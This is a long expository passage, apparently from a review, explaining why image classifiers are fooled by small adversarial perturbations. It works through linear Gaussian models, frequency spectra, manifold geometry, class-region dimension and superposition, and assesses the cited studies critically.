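The formula becomes simpler if the coordinates are waves instead of pixels. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, show that different frequency components of natural images are close to uncorrelated. Σ is then approximately diagonal, and the weight of each wave is

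wᵢ = μᵢ / σᵢ²,

the class mean divided by the variance within a class. If the variance falls as 1/f², doubling the frequency quadruples the weight for the same class difference. A faint pattern can therefore get a large weight if it varies very little among images of the same class.

### A worked example

In this example, images are made of only two waves, one coarse and one fine. The coarse wave differs more between classes, but it also varies far more within each class.

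| | Coarse wave | Fine wave |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | ±5 | ±0.1 |
| Variance within a class | 100 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy from this wave alone | 69% | 84% |
| Weight in the most accurate classifier | 0.05 | 10 |
| Share of the attack's energy | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Using both waves, the classifier is right about 87% of the time. Each class mean is about 5 units from the midpoint between the classes, but only 0.125 units from the decision boundary. An attacker can cross this distance by changing the fine wave and leaving the coarse one almost untouched.

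### The best weights under attack

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖, so accuracy under attack is

Φ( (w · μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that for these two Gaussian classes, no nonlinear classifier can do better under attack than the best linear one. In the version that Dan and colleagues give, the attacker in effect moves the two class means towards each other by a vector z, and the best weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z). With an ℓ2 budget, the most damaging z points along w, so z = λw for some number λ. Substituting this gives Σw = μ − λw, and therefore

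w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, with ε = λ‖w‖.

Here I is the identity matrix. λ is zero without an attack and grows with ε until ε is large enough to make the two classes coincide. The weight of each wave is now μᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ). A wave keeps almost all of its weight if its variance is far above λ, and loses almost all of it if its variance is far below λ. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the result to classes of unequal size, which changes the classifier's threshold but not the formula for the weights.

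In the example, λ = 10 corresponds to a budget of about 0.47. The weights become 0.045 for the coarse wave and 0.010 for the fine one, and about 95% of the attack's energy is now in the coarse wave.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε ≈ 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate without an attack | 87% | 0.1% |
| Most accurate under attack | 69% | 68% |

The budget is nearly five times the standard deviation of the fine wave but less than a twentieth of the coarse wave's. The robust classifier discards most of the information in the fine wave, which lowers its clean accuracy by 18 percentage points. It has no built-in bias toward low frequencies. If the two waves swapped their means and variances, the same calculation would show that the standard classifier was vulnerable to coarse patterns and the robust one to fine patterns.

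### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues describe the same problem as a mismatch between two distances. The attacker's budget limits the ℓ2 distance, while the classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the data naturally varies in that direction. In the example, a change of 0.1 in the fine wave and a change of 10 in the coarse wave are equally large in Mahalanobis distance, although the second is 100 times larger in ℓ2 distance. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction, which makes the two distances proportional.

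They also work out what robust training learns. Their model estimates the mean and covariance that make the attacked data most probable, instead of maximising accuracy directly, so its formula differs from the one above. The estimated mean stays correct, but every estimated variance rises by an amount between c and 2c, where c grows with the budget. This barely changes a large variance but greatly increases a tiny one, so the weights on low-variance patterns shrink.

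Their third theorem shows that, in the worst case, the robust classifier's gradient makes a smaller angle with the line between the two class means than the standard classifier's does. In the two-wave example, the angle falls from 89 degrees to 11. This may partly explain why robust models' gradients look meaningful, since the difference between the class means is more likely to resemble something recognizable than the same difference divided by the variances. However, a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the theorem cannot explain why a robust network's gradient follows the edges of the particular object in a photograph.

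### Checking the model against real images

The formula gives fine detail a large weight only if fine detail differs between the classes. If μᵢ is zero, the weight is zero, however small the variance. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) by removing the upper half of the cosine frequencies in each direction from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images was insensitive to changes at those frequencies and still classified about 90% of test images correctly.

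They also swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image. On ImageNet and handwritten digits, the directions in which small changes altered the network's answer largely shifted in frequency along with the data. Modas reports the same for perturbations on CIFAR-10. During adversarial training, the perturbations' energy was mainly at low frequencies on ordinary images but stayed at high frequencies on swapped ones. This is strong evidence that the data determine much of the perturbations' spectrum, as the linear model predicts.

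A nearly flat spectrum, like that of CIFAR-10 perturbations, could also arise in this model. If the variance and the class difference μᵢ both fall as 1/f², the weights are equal at all frequencies. Each fine wave then contains less class information than each coarse one, but higher octaves contain more waves, so every octave contributes equally to accuracy. A steeper fall in the class difference would give smoother perturbations, like those measured on ImageNet.

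Other evidence supports the link between low variance and vulnerability. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) notes that the best linear weights for image data are often larger in directions where the images vary less. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies data whose variances follow a power law. Among classifiers whose weights match the correct ones equally well, those that put their remaining weight on low-variance directions are more vulnerable. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018), the correlation between pixels falls off much faster with distance in perturbations than in images, as it would if the network gave extra weight to fine detail.

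### What training adds

The formula describes the best possible weights, but training may not reach them. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which the data vary a lot. In the two-wave example, a linear model trained by least squares would learn the weight of the coarse wave thousands of times faster than the weight of the fine wave. *Principal Components Bias* finds the same order in real networks, especially early in training. In a linear approximation of nonlinear networks, the weights along many of the lowest-variance directions hardly change. Networks may therefore give fine detail less weight than the formula predicts.

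Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, has a similar effect. Godfrey and colleagues show that in a one-layer linear model, it multiplies the weight of each wave by

τᵢ / (τᵢ + λ),

where τᵢ is the variance of the wave across all training images and λ is the strength of the penalty. With two Gaussian classes, a least-squares classifier with weight decay has weights proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, exactly the form that protects against an ℓ2 attack. Godfrey and colleagues predicted that more weight decay and more layers would make a network's sensitivity follow the spectrum of its training images more closely. Experiments with several convolutional networks mostly confirmed this, but the prediction can fail in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ResNets have such connections, and many of the measurements on CIFAR-10 come from ResNets.

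In practice, weight decay does not replace adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer of a digit classifier and found that even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, leaving more than 5% error on the training images. Adversarial training of the same kind of network worked well with a budget of 0.25. They point out that the adversarial penalty can fade once the model classifies an image confidently, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

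Real networks are also nonlinear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from an image to its one-step adversarial version. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and this path crossed many pieces, more than paths in random directions did. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. The finding does refute the assumption that a network is exactly linear near an image, but neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes. The success of one-step attacks suggests that the gradient often remains useful across them.

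### Small convolution kernels

A network's architecture can also favour fine detail. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the effect to the small filters in convolutional networks, which are often only three pixels wide. A filter this small cannot respond to only a narrow band of frequencies. For example, averaging three neighbouring pixels still passes the finest possible stripes at a third of their strength. A filter as wide as the image can respond to a single wave and ignore all others.

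They compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width kernels, convolutional networks with small kernels, and "locally connected" networks, which have small kernels with separate weights at each position. Perturbations of the small-kernel convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, and adding layers increased it. Perturbations of the locally connected networks had less, so the bias seems to need both small kernels and shared weights. Some of the networks were purely linear. These all compute a weighted sum of pixels, so the differences between them must come from the weights that training finds.

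In another test, the experimenters hid a faint signal for each class in one frequency band of the training and test images, then trained linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | Signal at low frequencies | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels, shared weights | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small kernels, separate weights | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width kernels | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
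| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Most of these linear networks score about 41% without a hidden signal, so full-width kernels made almost no use of the finer signals. Small shared kernels made the finer signals much easier to learn. But on handwritten digits, which have little useful fine detail, the perturbations had similar spectra across architectures. The architecture therefore seems to strengthen a signal that is already in the data.

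Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. Giving each image patch its own weights in the first layer lowered the frequencies further. Even so, PGD fooled every transformer on at least 99.7% of images. The lower frequencies may be specific to small images, since Krishnamachari and colleagues found the opposite tendency on ImageNet.

### Smooth activations and input gradients

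If vulnerability comes from large weights, penalising them should help. In a nonlinear network, the input gradient plays the role of the weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained ImageNet models on clean images only, with a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This penalty comes from the linear approximation to adversarial training described earlier, adapted to an ℓ∞ budget. A Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and zero after standard training. The local linear approximation therefore accounts for most of the robustness that adversarial training gives this model.

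Earlier attempts with this penalty had done much worse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the difference to activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. The common ReLU sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, while GELU has a rounded corner. Training to reduce the penalty requires computing how the gradient itself changes, and in a ReLU network it changes in sudden jumps. The researchers replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

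| Training | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 6.8% | 30.0% |
| Adversarial training | 31.6% | 32.6% |

Smooth activations are therefore important for training with the penalty but make little difference to adversarial training. "Smooth" here describes how the network's output responds to its input, not what the perturbation looks like.

The experimenters also compared the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. The correlation was −0.44 for the standard transformer, so its gradients tended to be larger in flat regions, and +0.57 for the two robust transformers. They then trained a model to align its class gradients with a map of the image's edges, without penalising the size of the gradients, and it reached 35.0% robust accuracy. Since sharp edges contain high frequencies, this is further evidence that a network can become robust without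 ignoring fine detail.

### "Spectral bias" is a different effect

The statement that neural networks learn low frequencies first usually refers to spectral bias, which Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) described in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a network with one input to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, and it learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as strong. "Frequency" here means how quickly the network's output rises and falls as the input changes, not how quickly brightness varies across an image, so the result does not contradict the points above.

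The spatial frequency a classifier responds to is independent of how rapidly its output varies with its input. A linear classifier whose weights form a checkerboard responds to the finest pattern an image can contain, but it is a very simple function because its output changes at a constant rate. A classifier that computed the sine of 100 times an image's average brightness would vary rapidly, even though it would respond only to the lowest spatial frequency. Spectral bias therefore doesn't prevent a network from giving fine detail large weights.

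In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) cite spectral bias alongside studies of image frequencies without making this distinction. They also argue that attackers prefer high frequencies because changing low ones requires a larger perturbation. They prove that the absolute pixel changes add up to at least the change in the zero-frequency coefficient. But the same inequality holds for every other coefficient, so it doesn't explain why attackers would prefer high frequencies.

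Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the two kinds of frequency separately. They altered the training labels by an amount that rose and fell as the images changed along a chosen direction. CIFAR-10 networks learned these alterations most readily when the direction was a low image frequency. The outputs of more accurate networks also varied more slowly between images of the same class and more quickly between images of different classes. The earlier finding that networks learn coarse image content first is thus compatible with spectral bias, but it probably has a separate cause, which is that photographs vary more at low frequencies.

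## Geometric explanations: directions away from natural images

In the linear model, a classifier can be fragile in directions along which images barely vary. Geometric explanations describe how a nonlinear network behaves in all such directions at once. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and nearly every point in that space looks like coloured static. Natural images lie on or near a much thinner curved surface, called a manifold. Small natural changes, such as turning an object or dimming the light, move an image along this surface. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an early version of the idea, in which each class has its own low-dimensional manifold.

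Training constrains a network's outputs on the manifold but puts almost no constraint on them in the space around it. There, the outputs depend on the network's starting weights, its architecture and whatever made the training images easiest to fit. An attacker can move an image in any direction, including those that training barely constrained.

### Why fine detail is only one case

Off-manifold directions include fine detail, which is weak in photographs, but also most smooth patterns. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images and 216 hold 95%. Low-frequency patterns span roughly 768 dimensions. Even if all 216 directions were smooth, at least 552 of those dimensions would remain, and they share less than 5% of the variance.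 As a simpler example, images of handwritten digits nearly always have a black border, so brightening the whole border evenly is a smooth change that leaves the manifold.

A change from one natural image to another can also contain a lot of fine detail. Moving a photograph sideways by a small distance s changes each wave by about 2πfs times its amplitude, where f is the wave's horizontal frequency. Since amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, the change is about the same size for all waves of the same orientation. The difference between a photograph and a slightly shifted copy therefore has about as much power in fine waves as in coarse ones, although both images are natural. So the nearly flat spectrum of CIFAR-10 perturbations is not enough to show that they leave the manifold.

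### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a shape for the decision boundary, the surface where a network's output changes from one class to another. In a simulation, they trained a network on clusters of red and blue points lying on a flat horizontal sheet inside a cube. The boundary first moved close to the sheet, then slowly formed shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones. It ended up almost parallel to the sheet and very close to it, although vertical walls would also have separated the colours.

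The shortest way across such a boundary is perpendicular to the manifold. This would explain why perturbations are so small and why they don't resemble the target class. It explains their graininess less well. Shamir and colleagues point out that a random direction perpendicular to the manifold spreads its energy thinly over all the pixels and looks like noise. But smooth directions can also be perpendicular to the manifold, and the model does not determine which directions a network will use.

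In this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. The distance to the boundary grows in the vertical direction but stays about the same along the sheet, so the gradient tilts towards the sheet and the perturbations start to resemble the target class.

The model also suggests a geometric explanation for the retraining experiment with wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats, and the attack moves each cat down by 2ε, to the "dog" side. A new network that learns to classify these images as dogs must put its boundary above them. If it leaves the same gap of ε, its boundary is ε below the original cats, where the first one was, and it classifies ordinary cats correctly.

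This works because the sheet has only one vertical direction. Real images have thousands of off-manifold directions, and two networks might use different ones. Nakkiran's perturbations fit that possibility, since they fooled one network but other networks learned almost nothing from them. Shamir and colleagues call the transfer of perturbations between networks the main open problem for their model.

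### Are perturbations unusually far off the manifold?

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Small changes to the code show which directions lie along the manifold near a given image. The team used these directions to split ℓ2 PGD perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The energy shares in the table follow from the length ratios they report.

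| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| On-manifold energy, random noise | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| On-manifold energy, perturbation | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| On-manifold share of the effect on class scores | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed by an on-manifold attack (unrestricted = 1) | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, as the model predicts, but so is random noise. On CIFAR-10 alone, the perturbations are slightly closer to perpendicular than noise is. The results show that networks make little special use of on-manifold directions, but not that they rely more on off-manifold ones.

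The longer distances in the last row add little independent evidence, because the energy shares roughly predict them. If an attack is limited to a share s of the gradient's energy, the linear approximation used earlier for low-frequency attacks predicts that it must go 1/√s times as far. The unrounded shares give factors of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to the measured values.

The on-manifold part of a perturbation was small but often meaningful. In one example, it opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2. When Shamir and colleagues restricted a whole attack on CIFAR-10 to the manifold, the attack recoloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings, making the aeroplane look more like a bird. The autoencoder makes almost any change look somewhat natural, so the fact that these changes went towards the target class is more informative than their natural appearance. On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes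 were still too small to alter what the picture showed.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of the off-manifold explanation for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x).

Only the weights wᵢ change during training, and the images lie exactly in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Each training step adds multiples of training images to wᵢ. Since no image has a component in the unused dimensions, the weights there keep their random starting values. If k neurons are active for an image, the part of the network's gradient that points off the subspace very probably has a length of at least

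√( kℓ / (2md) ).

With half the neurons active and nine-tenths of the dimensions unused, this is about 0.47, however long training lasts.

A second theorem shows that a single direction can flip the network's answer for any image in the subspace, with only the sign and size of the change depending on the image. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For images with 3,072 values, this condition allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues described the requirement as a limitation of their proof technique and observed similar effects in deeper networks.

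In the proof, perturbations look like static because they consist of numbers left over from the network's random initialization. If the images contained only low frequencies, these leftovers would be high-frequency noise. But two networks with different initializations would have unrelated leftovers, so this mechanism can't explain perturbations that fool many networks. It also can't explain universal patterns that contain dog heads and birds.

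Smaller starting weights reduce the effect, and so does weight decay, which multiplies the untouched weights by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 40,000 steps would shrink them to about 14% of their original size. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay are still easy to fool, so untouched weights are probably only part of the problem. In an experiment on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool with off-manifold and unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to attacks within the data's subspace.

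### Attacks that stay on the manifold

If networks were vulnerable only in directions off the manifold, attacks along it should fail. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested this on the task of deciding whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A formula generated the drawings, so the manifold was known exactly. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of them classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. A barely visible pixel attack reduced this to 12.86%, but the most effective on-manifold attack, which changed the formula's parameters, left it at 94.8%. Most of the remaining on-manifold errors were on drawings that people also found ambiguous.

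Results on photographs are less favourable to the manifold account. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) restricted ℓ2 attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network to either the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, or the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% with the first set, which they call on-manifold, and to 22% with the second. The network was therefore highly vulnerable in both sets of directions, and more so in the on-manifold ones.

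That label is too broad, however, because about 216 directions already hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, so most of the top 500 probably contain little natural variation. Xiao and colleagues also attacked through generative networks, which keep the result close to the manifold. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 50.2% accuracy under PGD but 8.5% under this attack. However, the generated images could be far from the originals in pixel distance, so the attack could make changes that the network had not learned to resist.

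The amount of training data may explain some of the difference between curves and photographs. With about 33,000 training drawings instead of 66 million, the curve classifier scored only 89.35% even without an attack. A network that has not fully learned the manifold will make mistakes on it, and an attacker can search for them.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that removing the directions in which images vary least does not make networks robust in practice. It should if the vulnerability came from directions that carry no information. They suggest that some low-variance directions are needed to tell the classes apart. For example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but it does not separate a hummingbird from a large insect. The presence of a beak does, although it varies little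 within each class.

Gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the data vary little. Haldar and colleagues argue that training usually stops too early, when the boundary separates the training examples but still passes close to many of them. They found that networks became considerably more robust, without training on adversarial examples, when they were trained for much longer or with optimisers that correct for the differences in variance between directions.

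The gap between the classes explains why this seems to contradict the linear model, in which giving a low-variance pattern its full weight makes a classifier fragile. In the two-wave example, the class averages differed by only 0.2 in the fine wave, so any classifier that relied on it was easy to fool. Haldar and colleagues assume that the classes do not overlap at all in the low-variance directions. Learning those directions properly helps if the gap there is wide compared with the attacker's budget, but relying on them remains dangerous if it is narrow.

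### When gradients align with perception

The manifold also offers an explanation for the recognisable gradients of robust models. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposes that gradients look meaningful when a model is robust to changes off the manifold but still sensitive to changes along it. For small random noise u, the model's output changes by about g · u, where g is the gradient. Averaging the squares gives

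(sensitivity to off-manifold noise) / (sensitivity to all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

where g_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. A model that ignores off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that lies along the manifold, and the reverse also holds. This is close to a restatement. The claim that people find on-manifold gradients meaningful is a separate hypothesis.

Robustness penalties penalise sensitivity equally in all directions but, as explained earlier, leave only the sensitivity needed to fit the training images. Off-manifold sensitivity can fall without reducing accuracy on those images, so it should fall first.

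The experimenters checked this with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at increasing strengths of several robustness methods, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. There were three stages:

- **Weak robustness.** The models were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- **Intermediate robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity had fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which had hardly changed. The gradients were most aligned with perception here.
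- **Excessive robustness.** The models also stopped responding to changes along the manifold. Accuracy fell steeply and alignment declined.

To measure alignment without human judges, the experimenters compared each gradient with the score, the gradient of the log probability density of images in a class:

∇ₓ log p(x | y).

This is the class direction that Ganz and colleagues also took from a diffusion model. It is approximately the difference between a noisy image and the model's cleaned-up version, divided by the variance of the noise. The researchers measured the similarity between score and gradient with LPIPS, which compares an AlexNet's responses to two images and agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity.

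The score is an imperfect yardstick. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of an ideal classifier's log probability is

∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x).

The last term is the general direction towards more natural images. Ganz and colleagues subtracted it from their targets, but the score still includes it, so a gradient can match the score partly by having the general look of a photograph.

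The experimenters also tested whether robust models respond to everything natural in an image or only to what predicts the label. They added a letter "A", which carried no information about the digit, to images of handwritten digits, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. The standard model was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust model. A robust gradient should therefore highlight the predictive parts of a picture rather than other visible parts. The predictive parts can include the background, such as the blue sky that a robust classifier appeared to associate with horses.

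### The size of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues shift attention from the manifold of natural images to the set of images that a network accepts. They define a class region as all inputs to which a network gives more than 90% probability for a class, and sample it with the searches from random noise described earlier. They then measure the participation ratio of the samples,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

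where the λᵢ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. In the two-wave example, with variances of 100 and 0.01, it is almost exactly 1.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this ratio is about 3,060 dimensions, the figure given earlier. It is about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for natural images of one class. (A different estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 24 for natural images.) The gap between standard networks and natural images is larger on ImageNet, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images.

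Samples from these regions became recognisable only in the lowest-dimensional regions of robust networks.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Appearance of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on class | Unrecognisable |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable for these three classes |

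Even the most robust regions differed from natural images in more than their spectra. Their samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

Salvatore and colleagues infer that high dimension causes vulnerability, because a region that extends in nearly every direction will pass close to any image. They support this with a simplified model in which a class region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and an effective radius R, placed at random among images with D values between 0 and 1. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is then about

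(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term shrinks as d grows, but the second depends on the region's size. For D = 3,072 and d = 3,060, the squared distance is about 2 if R is at least 22.6. If R is close to zero, the squared distance is 512, the same as for a single point. A high-dimensional region is therefore close to other images only if it is also very large. For comparison with the 22.6 needed here, the distance from the centre of the space to a corner is 27.7.

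The other evidence is a correlation across 18 networks. Networks with higher-dimensional regions tended to have lower robust accuracy, and their regions tended to be closer to random noise. The sampling method probably creates part of this correlation. If a tiny change is enough to make a standard network confident, the final image is still almost entirely the noise the search started from, and uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If the searches had started from plain blocks of colour, equally tiny changes would have left samples that varied mainly in three colour values, with a ratio near 3. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search had to go, which is itself a measure of robustness.

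The comparison with people is also uneven because it compares everything a network accepts with natural photographs only, although people accept many other pictures. They would recognise a dog in the middle of a frame filled with static, and the set of such pictures would have far more dimensions than the set of ordinary dog photographs.

The correlation is still informative about robust networks, where the searches had to move much further and sometimes reached recognisable animals. But robust training changes both the dimension of the regions and the accuracy under attack, so the correlation can't show which causes the other. A stronger test would reduce the dimension without adversarial training and check whether the network became harder to fool.

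## Superposition: many features sharing few dimensions

Geometric explanations describe which inputs a network accepts, while another explanation starts with how its layers store information. The numbers a layer outputs, called its activations, define a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many interpretability researchers assume that each property a network detects, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in this space. They call these properties features, while Ilyas and colleagues used the word for any function that turns an image into a number.

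A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap, and this arrangement is superposition. The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and a later layer that reads off feature j gets

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

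The sum is the interference. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one image.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, and a target feature has an overlap of 0.2, positive or negative, with each of the other 99. (This is about the typical size when the directions are spread evenly.) If an ordinary image contains three of the other features at strength 1, they shift the target's reading by at most 0.6. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.6 from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

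An attacker can do much more by changing all the other features slightly. In the table, each change has a total length of about 1.

| Change | Shift in the target's reading |
|---|---|
| Target raised by 1, others unchanged | 1.0 |
| Each of the 99 others changed by 0.1, with random signs | about 0.2 |
| Each of the 99 others changed by 0.1, with signs matching the overlaps | 2.0 |
| Best combination of all 100 | 2.2 |

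In the third row, each feature contributes only 0.02, but the contributions all have the same sign, so they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about pixels. If the features are spread evenly, the best attack moves the reading √(features/dimensions) times as far as it could if the features didn't overlap, which is √5 here. This calculation limits the changes in feature strength, whereas a real attacker is limited in how much they can change the pixels.

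Suppose the target is a dog's snout and the other features are just as meaningful, such as wheels, leaves and windows. Only a fifth of the best perturbation's energy then comes from the snout. The rest is a faint mixture of 99 other features, some added and some subtracted, whose only connection is that their directions overlap with the snout's. A person looking at the magnified perturbation would probably recognise none of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that this is why perturbations look like noise.

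### Toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a small network whose true features are known. It compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. Interference matters less when features are rarely present, so the network packs in more of them, often in regular arrangements. In one arrangement, two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. Each causes a negative reading in the other, which the ReLU sets to zero. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the same work found that vulnerability to perturbations of up to one-tenth of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed.

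Gorton and Lewis extended this test using 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, and attacked them with a single gradient step. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the attack from the 2022 work.

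Making features rarer also changes the test data, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. Adversarial training is a useful check because it does not change how rare the features are. It made the models less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one. But robust models were often less vulnerable than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

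### Estimating superposition in real networks

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations h from a dictionary of directions dᵢ, usually with many more directions than the layer has dimensions:

z = ReLU(Uh + b), h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Training keeps most of the strengths zᵢ at zero, so that each set of activations becomes a sum of a few dictionary directions.

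Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that the more robust networks have less superposition, since many overlapping features should be harder for an autoencoder to separate.

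Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. The difference could plausibly have another cause, though Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. A robust network ignores many small patterns in its input, so its activations may be simpler and easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap less. Shi and colleagues also object that nobody has tested the proxy for such confounding factors. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not vary superposition directly in real networks to see whether robustness changed.

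They also counted active dictionary directions. At the network's last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, as expected if the attack nudges many features at once. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. An autoencoder may also need more directions to represent any unusual activations, so the increase under PGD is not specific evidence of interference.

Another measure gives a different answer about adversarial training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

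F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

F measures how evenly a network's activity is spread across directions, and it equals k when k directions share the activity equally. In toy models, F correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, adversarial training sometimes increased F while improving robustness. F tended to rise when the task was simple for the size of the network and to fall when the task was hard or the network small. Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. F is an indirect measure of superposition, though, because it doesn't record how much the directions overlap. Still, the result shows that robust networks don't necessarily have fewer features.

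### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

The last layer of a classifier avoids the need for an autoencoder, because its weights contain one known direction for each class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first studied a linear network that compresses its input to h = Ex and scores each class c as w_c · h. The ℓ2 perturbation that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is

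δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

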